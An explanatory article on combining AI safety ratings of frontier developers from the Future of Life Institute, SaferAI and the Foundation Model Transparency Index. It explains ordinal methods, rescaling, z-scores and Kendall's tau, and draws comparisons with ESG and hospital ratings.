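# Combining AI Safety Ratings from Evaluators with Different Rubrics: Ordinal Methods

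## The ratings to be combined

AI safety ratings are public assessments of how carefully the companies that build advanced AI systems manage the risks those systems pose. Non-profit organisations and university groups produce them, mostly from material the companies publish, such as safety policies, technical papers and test results. Regulators, investors and business customers can use a rating to compare developers without reading all that material. Several groups now rate companies, each with its own criteria and scale, so anyone who wants a single overall assessment has to combine ratings that share no unit.

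Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received 2.67 grade points in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, gave it 34% on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave it 46 points out of 100. Together, these marks don't make clear whether Anthropic did well in absolute terms, but it came first in each rating among the five developers that appear in all three.

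Ordinal methods use only the order in which each evaluator ranks the companies, or the grades with no assumption about the distances between them.

An *evaluator* is the person, panel, organisation or AI system that assigns the ratings. An *item* is the thing the evaluator rates, which may be a company, a model or a published policy. The evaluator's *rubric* consists of its criteria, their weights and a description of each level of achievement. Applying the rubric to an item yields a *score*, a number or letter on the evaluator's own scale. Sorting the items by score yields a *ranking*, which may contain ties. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is a score, and Anthropic's first place among the twelve companies SaferAI assessed is a position in a ranking. Halving all of SaferAI's percentages would change every score but not the ranking.

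### What each evaluator rates

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, rates the company as a whole. Its winter 2025 edition covers eight companies and sorts 35 indicators into six domains:

- risk assessment: the tests for dangerous capabilities that a developer runs, or lets outsiders run;
- current harms: results on public safety benchmarks, plus matters such as user privacy and the watermarking of AI output;
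- safety frameworks: the company's written policy for severe risks;
- existential safety: plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing: openness about models, incidents and lobbying, and participation in voluntary agreements.

The evidence comes from public sources up to 8 November 2025 and from a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai returned the questionnaire, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

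SaferAI rates frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which catastrophic risks they monitor, what test results would trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies have published one following commitments they made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Stelling and colleagues assessed those twelve documents against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and disregarded everything else the companies had published. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also counted research papers and model documentation. The team dropped these partly because large companies publish more, which could tilt the comparison in their favour, and partly because a framework is a standing commitment while a paper may describe something the company did once.

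The team acknowledges that, because of this narrow scope, a company with good internal practice and a vague policy can score below one with a detailed policy that it does not follow. For instance, xAI promises in its framework to share evaluation results, but it then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A rating based only on the framework's text cannot reflect that omission.

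Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They check whether each developer has made public each of 100 pieces of information about its flagship model and the practices around it. Thirty-four of these indicators concern the resources that went into the model (training data, computing power, energy and water use), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, from usage statistics to enforcement of the terms of use. Some bear directly on safety, such as whether the developer publishes its risk evaluations, its risk thresholds or a whistleblower policy, but many do not. Developers earn points for being open, regardless of what they disclose. For example,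 a developer can earn a point by stating that it does not have a figure and naming the supplier that does.

The three rubrics partly overlap, in one case by design. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that its safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's set of indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, while FLI's own reviewers do all the grading. The winter 2025 edition has the same four indicators in that domain. Agreement between FLI and SaferAI about a company is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators who had worked entirely separately.

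Two smaller projects also rate companies. AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman alone, scored companies in percentages on a wide range of safety practices, not only their written frameworks. He no longer maintains it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates the last update to 15 September 2025, but FLI still builds on his record of the safety research that companies publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers only whether companies have kept the pledges they made at the Seoul summit. This is much easier to check than overall safety. For example, at the time of SaferAI's assessment, six signatories, including Mistral, had promised a framework and published none.

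### From evidence to a score

FLI relies on expert judgement and constrains it lightly. The winter 2025 panel had eight members, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. The 2026 edition describes the procedure in detail. Each reviewer receives a file of evidence on every company and gives a letter grade in the domains that match his or her expertise, so not everyone grades everything. The file contains grading scales that describe absolute standards, which means that reviewers should grade a company against the description and not against its competitors; in principle all could fail. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. FLI then converts the letters into grade points, averages them over the reviewers in each domain, and averages the six domain results:

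score = (1/6) × Σ_d [ (1/n_d) × Σ_r g(r, d) ]

Here g(r, d) is the number of grade points that reviewer r gives the company in domain d, and n_d is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. The winter edition lists A, B, C, D and F as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The summer 2026 edition adds plus and minus grades, such as 4.3 for an A+ and 3.7 for an A-.

The formula weights the six domains equally, so information sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as existential safety, with four. In winter 2025, Anthropic's A- in information sharing could therefore make up for much of its D in existential safety.

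FLI also publishes an overall letter grade, which carries less information than the number because each letter covers a range of scores. The C+ range begins at 2.3 points and the B- range at 2.7. In winter 2025 Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) both received a C+, so ranking the companies by letter would have produced a tie for first place, even though Anthropic was clearly ahead on points. In summer 2026 OpenAI's score fell 0.03 points to 2.28, which lowered its letter to C.

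Unfortunately for an ordinal analysis, FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether an average of 2.67 comes from eight reviewers who agree, from strict and lenient graders who put the companies in the same order, or from reviewers who disagree about the order too.

SaferAI's scoring leaves less to discretion. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 25% means partial coverage, 50% means moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". SaferAI weights the criteria by its own view of their importance and gives equal weight to four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic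 scores 26, 21, 41 and 49% on these, which averages to its overall 34%. OpenAI leads on the first two dimensions, with 32 and 28%, but scores lower than Anthropic on the other two.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency. Stelling and colleagues publish the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, which makes their scores far easier to dispute than FLI's. They also concede that the line between "partially" and "moderately" is not always sharp. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one percentage point, and Meta leads Google DeepMind by the same margin, so a few different decisions between those two ratings could reverse the order of either pair.

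The scores are low in large part because SaferAI measures a young industry against practices that other industries developed over decades, a benchmark it calls aspirational. The median score is 18%, and even a hypothetical company that took the best provision on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would score 51%.

The FMTI gives a company one point for each indicator it satisfies, and the total is its score. Two team members independently judged whether the disclosure sufficed for each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. This is good agreement, as one would expect when the question is whether a specific piece of information is public.

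The larger source of variation is how the information reached the scorers. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own reports for the index, but Anthropic and xAI did not. According to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team compiled those two companies' reports from public sources, using an AI agent to help find material they had missed. Company-written reports scored about twice as high on average. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies disclosing information that outsiders could not have found, but add that companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. Every company could then contest its initial marks or disclose more, and this stage raised scores by 9.71 points on average. By comparison, Anthropic and Google finished five points apart. An FMTI score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company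 put into the exercise. Anthropic ranked first among the five without writing its own report, though it did engage at the second stage.

### Five companies on three scales

FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI have five companies in common. The table gives each company's score and, in brackets, its rank among the five. The last column shows FLI's most recent scores, from July 2026.

| Company | FLI, winter 2025 (grade points, A = 4.0) | SaferAI (%) | FMTI 2025 (out of 100) | FLI, summer 2026 (grade points, A = 4.0) |
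| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1) | 34 (1) | 46 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2) | 33 (2) | 35 (3) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3) | 20 (4) | 41 (2) | 2.01 (3) |
| Meta | 1.10 (5) | 21 (3) | 31 (4) | 1.32 (4) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 16 (5) | 14 (5) | 0.65 (5) |

The FMTI score for Google covers the parent company, while the other two ratings cover its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The FMTI paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage but 46 and 31 in others. The higher figures are correct, because with them the scores of all thirteen companies in the index sum to 529, which gives the published mean of 40.69. The lower figures would give a mean of 40.23. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, also gives Meta 31. The order of the five companies is the same with either pair of figures.

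Anthropic's first place there depends on which companies are included. In the full index it comes fourth, behind IBM with 95 points, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Neither FLI nor SaferAI rates those three.

For the comparison among evaluators, the winter 2025 edition of FLI's index is the right one to use even though a newer one exists. The other two ratings describe the companies as they were in 2025. The FMTI team took each company's flagship model as of May 2025, heard the companies' responses in August and September, and published in December. SaferAI read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and closed its assessment before version 3 came out in February 2026. FLI's evidence for the winter edition ends in November 2025, close to both. Its evidence for the summer edition runs to 3 June 2026 and takes in Anthropic's version 3, which the edition criticises for retreating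 from earlier commitments to pause development. (SaferAI has updated its ratings too, in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute; the percentages in the table are from the earlier assessment.)

The choice of edition affects the order of the companies as well as their scores. Between winter and summer, FLI's score for Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and its score for xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65, so the two changed places. Meta returned the questionnaire in 2026 and xAI did not, the reverse of the previous round, and taking part is itself one of FLI's indicators. The averages don't show how much of the change comes from this. FLI's summer scores put Meta above xAI, as SaferAI's and the FMTI's do, so using them would make the three evaluators appear to agree. But in the winter edition, which covers the same period as the other two ratings, FLI's panel scored xAI higher.

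The score levels in the three 2025 columns have very little in common. As a share of an A, FLI's score for Anthropic is about 67%, roughly double SaferAI's score for the same company. FLI's score for xAI, converted the same way, is 29%, not far below SaferAI's score for Anthropic. An average of such numbers would mostly reflect how strict each evaluator is and how widely it spreads its marks.

The order looks more consistent than the levels, though it is far from perfect. Anthropic is first in all three rankings, OpenAI is second or third, xAI is fourth or fifth, and Google DeepMind and Meta move around more. Three random, independent rankings of five companies would agree on first place one time in 25, so the agreement on Anthropic is suggestive. It is still weak evidence, because people notice such coincidences after seeing the data, and because FLI and SaferAI share some data. The case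 for ordinal methods needs a more general, testable claim. It is that the levels evaluators assign are unreliable, because they depend on the rubric and the evaluator's strictness, while the order of the companies is stable across evaluators and editions.

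## What different rubrics do to a rating

Two evaluators can give a company different scores even when they agree about its quality. If both find its safety policy middling, a strict evaluator might give it 30% and a generous one a B. They differ in *calibration*, which is how an evaluator converts perceived quality into a score, including how strict it is and how widely it spreads its scores. Scores can also differ because evaluators assess different things. One may grade the written policy while the other counts the facts the company has published about its model. Both can then be right and still rank two companies in opposite orders.

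Rubrics can differ in how strictly they are applied and in what they measure. Ordinal methods remove only the first kind of difference, because an evaluator who is consistently strict, or consistently cautious with high marks, still puts the companies in the same order as a more lenient one would.

### One quality on two scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by what the numbers on them mean. On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. On an *ordinal* scale a larger number means more of the quality, but the size of the gap between two numbers means nothing. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps mean equal differences, though zero is arbitrary. On a *ratio* scale, such as length, zero means none of the quality, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

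Each type of scale tolerates certain changes to its numbers. Lengths can go from inches to centimetres with nothing lost. An ordinal scale tolerates any *order-preserving rescaling*, which is any function f such that, for all items i and j with scores s(i) and s(j),

s(i) > s(j) exactly when f(s(i)) > f(s(j))

Taking logarithms of positive scores preserves their order, and so does adding 40 points to every score above the middle. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that don't change between equally legitimate versions of the numbers. The item in the middle of a ranking stays there after any order-preserving rescaling, but a different item may become the closest to the mean. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes a passage in which Stevens calls it "of questionable propriety" to compute means when only the rank order is known. He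 also conceded that people who did so often got useful results, and some later statisticians rejected his scheme as too restrictive.

A safety rating's type isn't always obvious. The FMTI counts disclosures, and 40 disclosures are twice as many as 20. But as a measure of a company's transparency, the count is safer to treat as ordinal, because the ten easiest disclosures may add much less transparency than the ten hardest. SaferAI's percentages are less precise than they look, because the team chose the numbers for its seven levels and spaced them unevenly. Suppose one framework gets 10% and 50% on two equally weighted criteria, and another gets 25% on both. The first averages 30% and the second 25%, but they would tie at 33% if the seven levels were evenly spaced.

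The problem gets worse when two evaluators use different scales. Suppose evaluator 1 scores company X at 80 out of 100 and company Y at 60, while evaluator 2 gives X a C and Y a B. To average these ratings, one must first turn the letters into numbers, and there are at least two familiar ways to do it. One is to divide grade points by 4, which makes a C 50% and a B 75%. Another is to use the percentages a teacher might have in mind, say 75% for a C and 85% for a B.

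| Coding of evaluator 2's letters | Average for X | Average for Y | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade points over 4 (C = 50, B = 75) | (80 + 50) / 2 = 65 | (60 + 75) / 2 = 67.5 | Y |
| Classroom percentages (C = 75, B = 85) | (80 + 75) / 2 = 77.5 | (60 + 85) / 2 = 72.5 | X |

Evaluator 1 puts X ahead of Y by 20 points, while Evaluator 2 gives Y a B and X a C. Evaluator 2 never said how many points separate the two grades, so whoever averages the ratings has to choose a number. X wins the average if that number is less than 20, and Y wins if it is more. The person choosing it therefore decides the winner, quite possibly without noticing.

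The same thing can happen with any pair of items on which the evaluators disagree, because stretching one evaluator's scale far enough makes the average follow that evaluator's order. But if every evaluator places X above Y, the average does too, under every order-preserving coding. Among the five companies that FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI all rated in 2025, Anthropic comes first under every such coding. The coding can determine whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind comes second, since the FMTI puts Google DeepMind ahead and the other two put OpenAI ahead.

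### Why the widest spread has the most influence

Numerical scales have a related problem. Any score can be written as the evaluator's mean plus some number of standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of the scores from their mean). Call evaluator k's mean m_k, its standard deviation d_k, and the standing of item i with that evaluator, in standard deviations, z_k(i). The plain average over K evaluators is then

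average(i) = (1/K) × Σ_k m_k + (1/K) × Σ_k d_k × z_k(i)

The first term is the same for every item, so strictness doesn't affect the order as long as every evaluator has rated every item. Otherwise, a company rated only by the lenient evaluators has an unfair advantage. The second term is the sum of the item's standings, each weighted by that evaluator's standard deviation. An evaluator who spreads scores twice as widely therefore has twice the influence, even though nobody chose to give that evaluator more weight.

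Different rubrics can spread ratings over very different ranges. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) studied six agencies that rate companies for investors on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Among the firms that all six rated, the standard deviation was 23.09 points for Refinitiv and 1.22 for MSCI, which uses a ten-point scale. In a plain average of the two, a difference of one standard deviation at Refinitiv would count as much as a difference of about 19 standard deviations at MSCI. The gap between MSCI's best and worst firms, 9.2 points, is less than half a standard deviation at Refinitiv, so MSCI's ratings would have little effect on the average.

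For the five AI companies, FLI's scores span only 1.57 grade points, compared with 18 percentage points for SaferAI and 32 points for the FMTI. If you average the published numbers, FLI hardly affects the result. If you first convert its scores into percentages of an A, they span 39 points and FLI has the most influence of the three.

The usual remedy is to average the z-scores, z_k(i) in the formula, which gives all evaluators the same spread. This works well if evaluators differ in spread only out of habit. But sometimes an evaluator gives similar scores because it found the companies similar, and z-scores then give its trivial distinctions as much weight as another evaluator's large ones. Averaging z-scores also requires that distances within each evaluator's scale be meaningful, and that the evaluators rated equally good and equally varied sets of companies.

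With few companies, z-scores also depend heavily on which companies are in the group. Google's six-point lead over OpenAI on the FMTI is about 0.55 standard deviations among the five. Without xAI, whose score of 14 widens the spread, the same lead is 1.05 standard deviations. More careful statistical methods can correct for strict and lenient evaluators, but they need far more overlapping ratings than five companies provide.

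An item's percentile is the share of the other items that it beats. It depends only on the order of the items, so no order-preserving rescaling can change it. But averaging percentiles brings distances back in, because it treats every step in rank as equal. Anthropic's lead of one percentage point over OpenAI in SaferAI's rating would count as much as OpenAI's lead of twelve over Meta. Percentiles also have to be computed over the same companies in each rating. On the FMTI, Anthropic beats all four of the others in the group of five, but only nine of the other twelve in the full index.

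### What two scales must have in common

The economist Amartya Sen worked out in the 1970s what one has to assume about several scales before combining them. He was writing about the welfare of different people, but the same analysis applies to evaluators. He asked which changes to the numbers should not affect the result. The more such changes one allows, the less one assumes about how the scales relate.

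| What the scales share | Changes that must not affect the result | What one can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order only | A separate order-preserving rescaling for each evaluator | Whether a given evaluator places X above Y |
| Differences | One multiplication common to all, plus a separate constant for each evaluator | Whether evaluator 1's gap between X and Y exceeds evaluator 2's |
| Levels | One order-preserving rescaling common to all | Whether evaluator 1's score for X exceeds evaluator 2's score for Y |

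If the scales share differences, we can rank companies by their average rating even when one evaluator is much stricter than another. In the example with letters, we would only need to know whether evaluator 2's step from C to B is larger or smaller than evaluator 1's 20 points. If the scales share levels, we can say that a company's worst grade from any evaluator was a C, or that its middle grade was a B, but we still can't average the grades. Neither assumption implies the other. Two thermometers may have degrees of the same size but different zeros, and two panels may agree on what counts as a B without agreeing on how much better it is than a C.

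Sen also showed that knowing the distances within each evaluator's scale doesn't help if nothing connects the scales. Arrow's theorem, an earlier proof that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, still applies. Z-scores connect the scales by treating their spreads as equal, but this lets xAI's score affect the comparison between Google and OpenAI.

FLI tries to make each grade mean the same level to all its reviewers by having them grade against absolute standards. It then averages grade points, which also requires the gaps between grades to mean the same to every reviewer, and it is less clear that the standards achieve this. FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI have no common standards, so no one can say whether 50% from SaferAI is better or worse than 50 points on the FMTI. Without some further assumption, anyone combining the three can use only the order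 in which each ranks companies.

### Different qualities under one name

So far, the evaluators have all judged the same quality, and keeping only the order of their ratings has been a sensible precaution. When they judge different qualities, their orders can conflict, and rescaling the ratings cannot reconcile them.

ESG ratings provide unusually good evidence on this because Berg and colleagues obtained the agencies' underlying indicators as well as their overall ratings. They compared ratings of 924 firms that all six agencies rated in 2014. They first gave every agency's ratings the same mean and spread, so differences in strictness or spread can't explain their results. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

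Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. Berg and colleagues explain the contrast with ESG ratings by noting that credit raters all estimate the probability of default and work from accounts that follow mature reporting standards. Neither ESG raters nor AI safety raters have these advantages, so ESG ratings are probably the better guide to how closely AI safety ratings will agree.

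Berg and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. Agencies differ in *scope* when one counts an attribute that the other ignores, such as lobbying. They differ in *measurement* when they assess the same attribute with different indicators. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases workers bring. They differ in *weight* when they attach different importance to the same attribute.

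To separate these, the researchers sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and supply chain. For each agency, they averaged a firm's indicators within each category to get a category score. They then found the non-negative weights that best reproduced the agency's overall ratings from its category scores. These weighted sums accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings, so they are a fair stand-in for the agencies' real formulas.

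With category scores and weights in hand, Berg and colleagues could take any two agencies, a and b, and split the difference between their ratings of a firm:

difference = scope + measurement + weight

- scope is the part that comes from categories only one of the two agencies covers;
- measurement is (C_a − C_b) × w\*, where C_a and C_b are the two agencies' scores in the categories they share and w\* is a single set of weights fitted to both;
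- weight is C_a × (w_a − w\*) − C_b × (w_b − w\*), which is the remainder, due to the agencies' own weights w_a and w_b.

The products here are sums over categories. Each source's contribution is its share of the variance of the difference across all firms.

Averaged over the fifteen pairs of agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%. The small contribution from weight is surprising, because rubrics differ most visibly in their weights. For example, none of the three categories that matter most to the agency KLD are among the top three at Moody's ESG. Even so, getting the agencies to agree on weights would barely reduce the disagreement between their ratings.

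The split between measurement and scope is less robust and varies a lot between pairs of raters. Scope accounts for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data, but only 12% of the disagreement between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv. An alternative decomposition makes scope as important as measurement on average. The split also depends on how fine the categories are. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. When they used 26 broad categories instead of 64, measurement's share rose to 60%. The finding that weight matters little held in all of these checks.

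Some of the measurement results are hard to explain as differences of opinion. Whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board is a matter of public record, yet the agencies' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated.

Adding more evaluators would reduce measurement differences if they were random errors, and part of the disagreement does seem to be random. Correlations were lower for single categories such as water (0.36) and energy (0.38) than for the environmental ratings as a whole (0.53), which suggests that some errors cancel within an agency's total. But Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*, in which an agency that scores a firm well in one category tends to score it well in the others.

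They measured this by comparing how well different information predicts the variation in category scores. The firm and category a score belongs to predict 47% of the variation. Adding how the agency tends to treat that firm raises this to 62%, and the extra 15 points are the rater effect. When an agency's errors run in the same direction across a firm's categories, they don't cancel in the total, so they affect the agency's ranking.

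Berg and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest two possible ones that apply equally to AI ratings. Analysts often specialise in firms, so a good general impression of a firm can influence its scores in every category. Some agencies also won't give a firm a good score on an indicator if it leaves the matching question in their questionnaire blank, whatever the firm does in practice. Something similar could partly explain the FMTI's higher scores for companies that wrote their own reports.

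Switching to rankings doesn't remove the disagreement. In an earlier draft of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) counted the firms that came in the top fifth of all six agencies' rankings. Each top fifth held 184 firms, but only 15 firms were in all six. Unrelated rankings would be expected to have none in common, but 15 is still far fewer than an investor looking for agreed leaders would hope for. The agencies agreed somewhat more about the worst firms, with 23 in the bottom fifth of all six rankings.

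### Hospitals

American hospital ratings show the same thing in a field closer to safety. Austin, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion*, compared four national systems (U.S. News & World Report, Healthgrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports). A total of 844 hospitals were high performers in at least one system. According to NEJM Journal Watch, only 85 of these were high performers in two systems and 3 in three. None were high performers in all four.

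These numbers make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. HealthExec notes that only 83 hospitals had ratings from all four systems, so most of the 844 could not have been high performers in all four. Healthgrades listed only the 100 best hospitals, so its list couldn't overlap much with a group of several hundred. Still, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?* reports that some hospitals were high performers in one system and low performers in another, which neither missing ratings nor the length of a list can explain.

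Matthew Austin, the lead author, said in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015) that the ratings disagreed because each system "measured a different construct" and weighted its measures differently. Some relied on whether hospitals followed recommended safety practices, others on reputation among doctors or on patients' experience. Spokesmen for some of the rating groups largely agreed, replying that their ratings served different purposes and that consumers could work this out. If they are right, patients should choose the rating that fits their question, and a combined ranking would obscure the differences in purpose.

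Austin and colleagues looked mainly at the top and bottom of each rating scale. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared the whole distributions of Leapfrog's letter grades and the stars from Hospital Compare, a US government service, for 2,384 hospitals. Its data can be used to separate differences in calibration from real disagreement. After both ratings were converted to a scale from 1 to 5, they differed for 70% of hospitals, and by two or more levels for 25.1%.

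Much of the 70% comes from the coding. Leapfrog gave 688 hospitals an A and 6 an F, while Hospital Compare gave 333 hospitals five stars and 171 one star. If the two had put the hospitals in exactly the same order and kept the number of hospitals at each grade, 57% of hospitals would still have received different numbers, because an A is easier to get than five stars. But only about 0.5% would have differed by two levels or more. Nearly all of the 25.1% is therefore disagreement about the order, which no recoding could remove. The rank correlation between the two ratings, which runs from -1 to 1 and ignores calibration, was only 0.37.

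Hospital data also suggest some caution about the ESG study's finding that weights play a small role. *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights* (Pollock, Ubl and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the scores of 2,700 hospitals 100,000 times, each time with new random weights for the 45 measures behind the US government's star ratings. Nearly half of the hospitals (47.7%) reached the top tenth at least once. Once in 100,000 runs is a low bar, so the share that got there in at least half of the runs is more informative. It was only 9.0% of all hospitals and 61.8% of those with five stars.

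So more than a third of the five-star hospitals would usually drop out of the top tenth if someone else chose the weights, even with the same measures and data. The two studies are compatible because Berg and colleagues compared weights that agencies had actually chosen, across the whole range of firms, whereas Pollock and colleagues tried arbitrary weights and looked only at the top of the ranking.

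### Mistral's complaint

AI safety ratings have already produced a dispute of this kind. The French developer Mistral received a failing grade in FLI's summer 2026 index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company objected that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases open-weight models, whose numerical parameters are public, so anyone can run or modify them. It argues that its customers can therefore build in the safety controls their situation requires. It also argues that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that because outsiders can examine them.

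This is mostly an argument about scope. FLI's index gives developers credit for the safeguards and policies they maintain. Mistral wants credit for controls that its customers add, and for reducing the concentration of power, which it considers a safety benefit. A critic could reply that anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and that the developer can't recall the model afterwards. Learning that the other side used a different grading scale wouldn't change either side's mind.

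It is also unclear how much of Mistral's low grade has to do with openness. The three companies with failing grades, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer FLI's questionnaire.

Ranking the companies instead of grading them would not change Mistral's place in FLI's order. If another evaluator treated open release as a major safety benefit, it might rank Mistral near the top, and a method that combined the two rankings would probably put the company in the middle, where neither evaluator thinks it belongs. The result would also depend on how many evaluators with each view published ratings, which has no bearing on whether open release makes AI safer.

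Where two rubrics overlap, comparing only the shared part is more informative. FLI's safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, so FLI's grades in that domain cover nearly the same scope as SaferAI's ranking. Any remaining disagreement would come from how the two evaluators judged the frameworks and weighted the indicators, or from changes to the frameworks between the two assessments. FLI's overall score is less comparable because it also covers five domains that SaferAI did not set out to rate.

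## Measuring agreement with rank correlation

A *rank correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Rescaling an evaluator's scores doesn't change it as long as the rescaling preserves their order. The two usual versions are Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of items the two rankings put in the same order, and Spearman's rho, which is based on how much each item's position differs between the rankings. Kendall's W extends rho to three or more evaluators.

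### Kendall's tau

The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938 to take every pair of items and check whether both rankings place the same one ahead. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, as a share of all pairs:

tau = (C − D) / N

Here C is the number of pairs that the two evaluators rank in the same order, D is the number they rank in opposite orders, and N = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n items.

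Five companies make ten pairs. In 2025 the three evaluators ordered them as follows:

- FLI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta
- SaferAI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI
- FMTI: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI

FLI and SaferAI disagree about whether Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta and whether xAI is ahead of Meta. They agree on the other eight pairs, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. FLI and the FMTI also disagree on two pairs (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), as do SaferAI and the FMTI (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta). Tau is therefore 0.6 in all three comparisons.

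If you pick two of the companies at random, the chance that two evaluators agree on which is better is (1 + tau)/2, or 80% here. An 80% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because evaluators who tossed coins would agree half the time.

### Ties and tau-b

Letter grades produce ties. In winter 2025 FLI gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each, and xAI and Meta a D each. A tied pair counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement, so tau would stay below 1 even if the other evaluator agreed with FLI on every pair that the letters decide. Kendall's tau-b partly corrects for this by making the denominator smaller:

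tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁) × (N − T₂))

T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second evaluators tie. FLI's letter grades tie two of the ten pairs among the five companies. SaferAI has no ties, and it agrees with FLI's grades on seven of the remaining eight pairs and disagrees on one, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tau-b is (7 − 1)/√(8 × 10) = 0.67. The FMTI also has a tau-b of 0.67 with FLI's grades, but it disagrees with them on OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

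Both values are higher than the 0.6 from FLI's scores only because letter grades are coarser. FLI scored xAI 0.07 grade points above Meta, while the other two evaluators put Meta ahead. The letter grades hide this disagreement because FLI gave both companies a D. A tau-b from letter grades is therefore not comparable with a tau from scores. Tau-b also can't reach 1 when only one evaluator has ties, and its maximum here is 0.89.

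The same formula works for the part of FLI's index that overlaps most with SaferAI's ranking. According to the Future of Life Institute, its panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, and xAI and Meta a D+. These grades give a clear order for six pairs of companies. SaferAI ranks five of those pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 10) = 0.52. The ties in FLI's grades limit the maximum to 0.77.

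The exception is again Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues rate Meta above Google DeepMind, the reverse of the order in AI Lab Watch (20% for Google DeepMind, 5% for Meta) and FLI's index. They attribute the difference to their narrower scope. Meta's framework makes firmer commitments to model risks and monitor systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording.

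Differences in scope can't be the whole explanation, because FLI's panel graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta even in the frameworks domain, where the scope is nearly the same. A modest difference in weights would reverse SaferAI's order. Meta leads on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, but Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, the measures that keep risk down. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35%, and reducing the others equally, would put Google DeepMind ahead.

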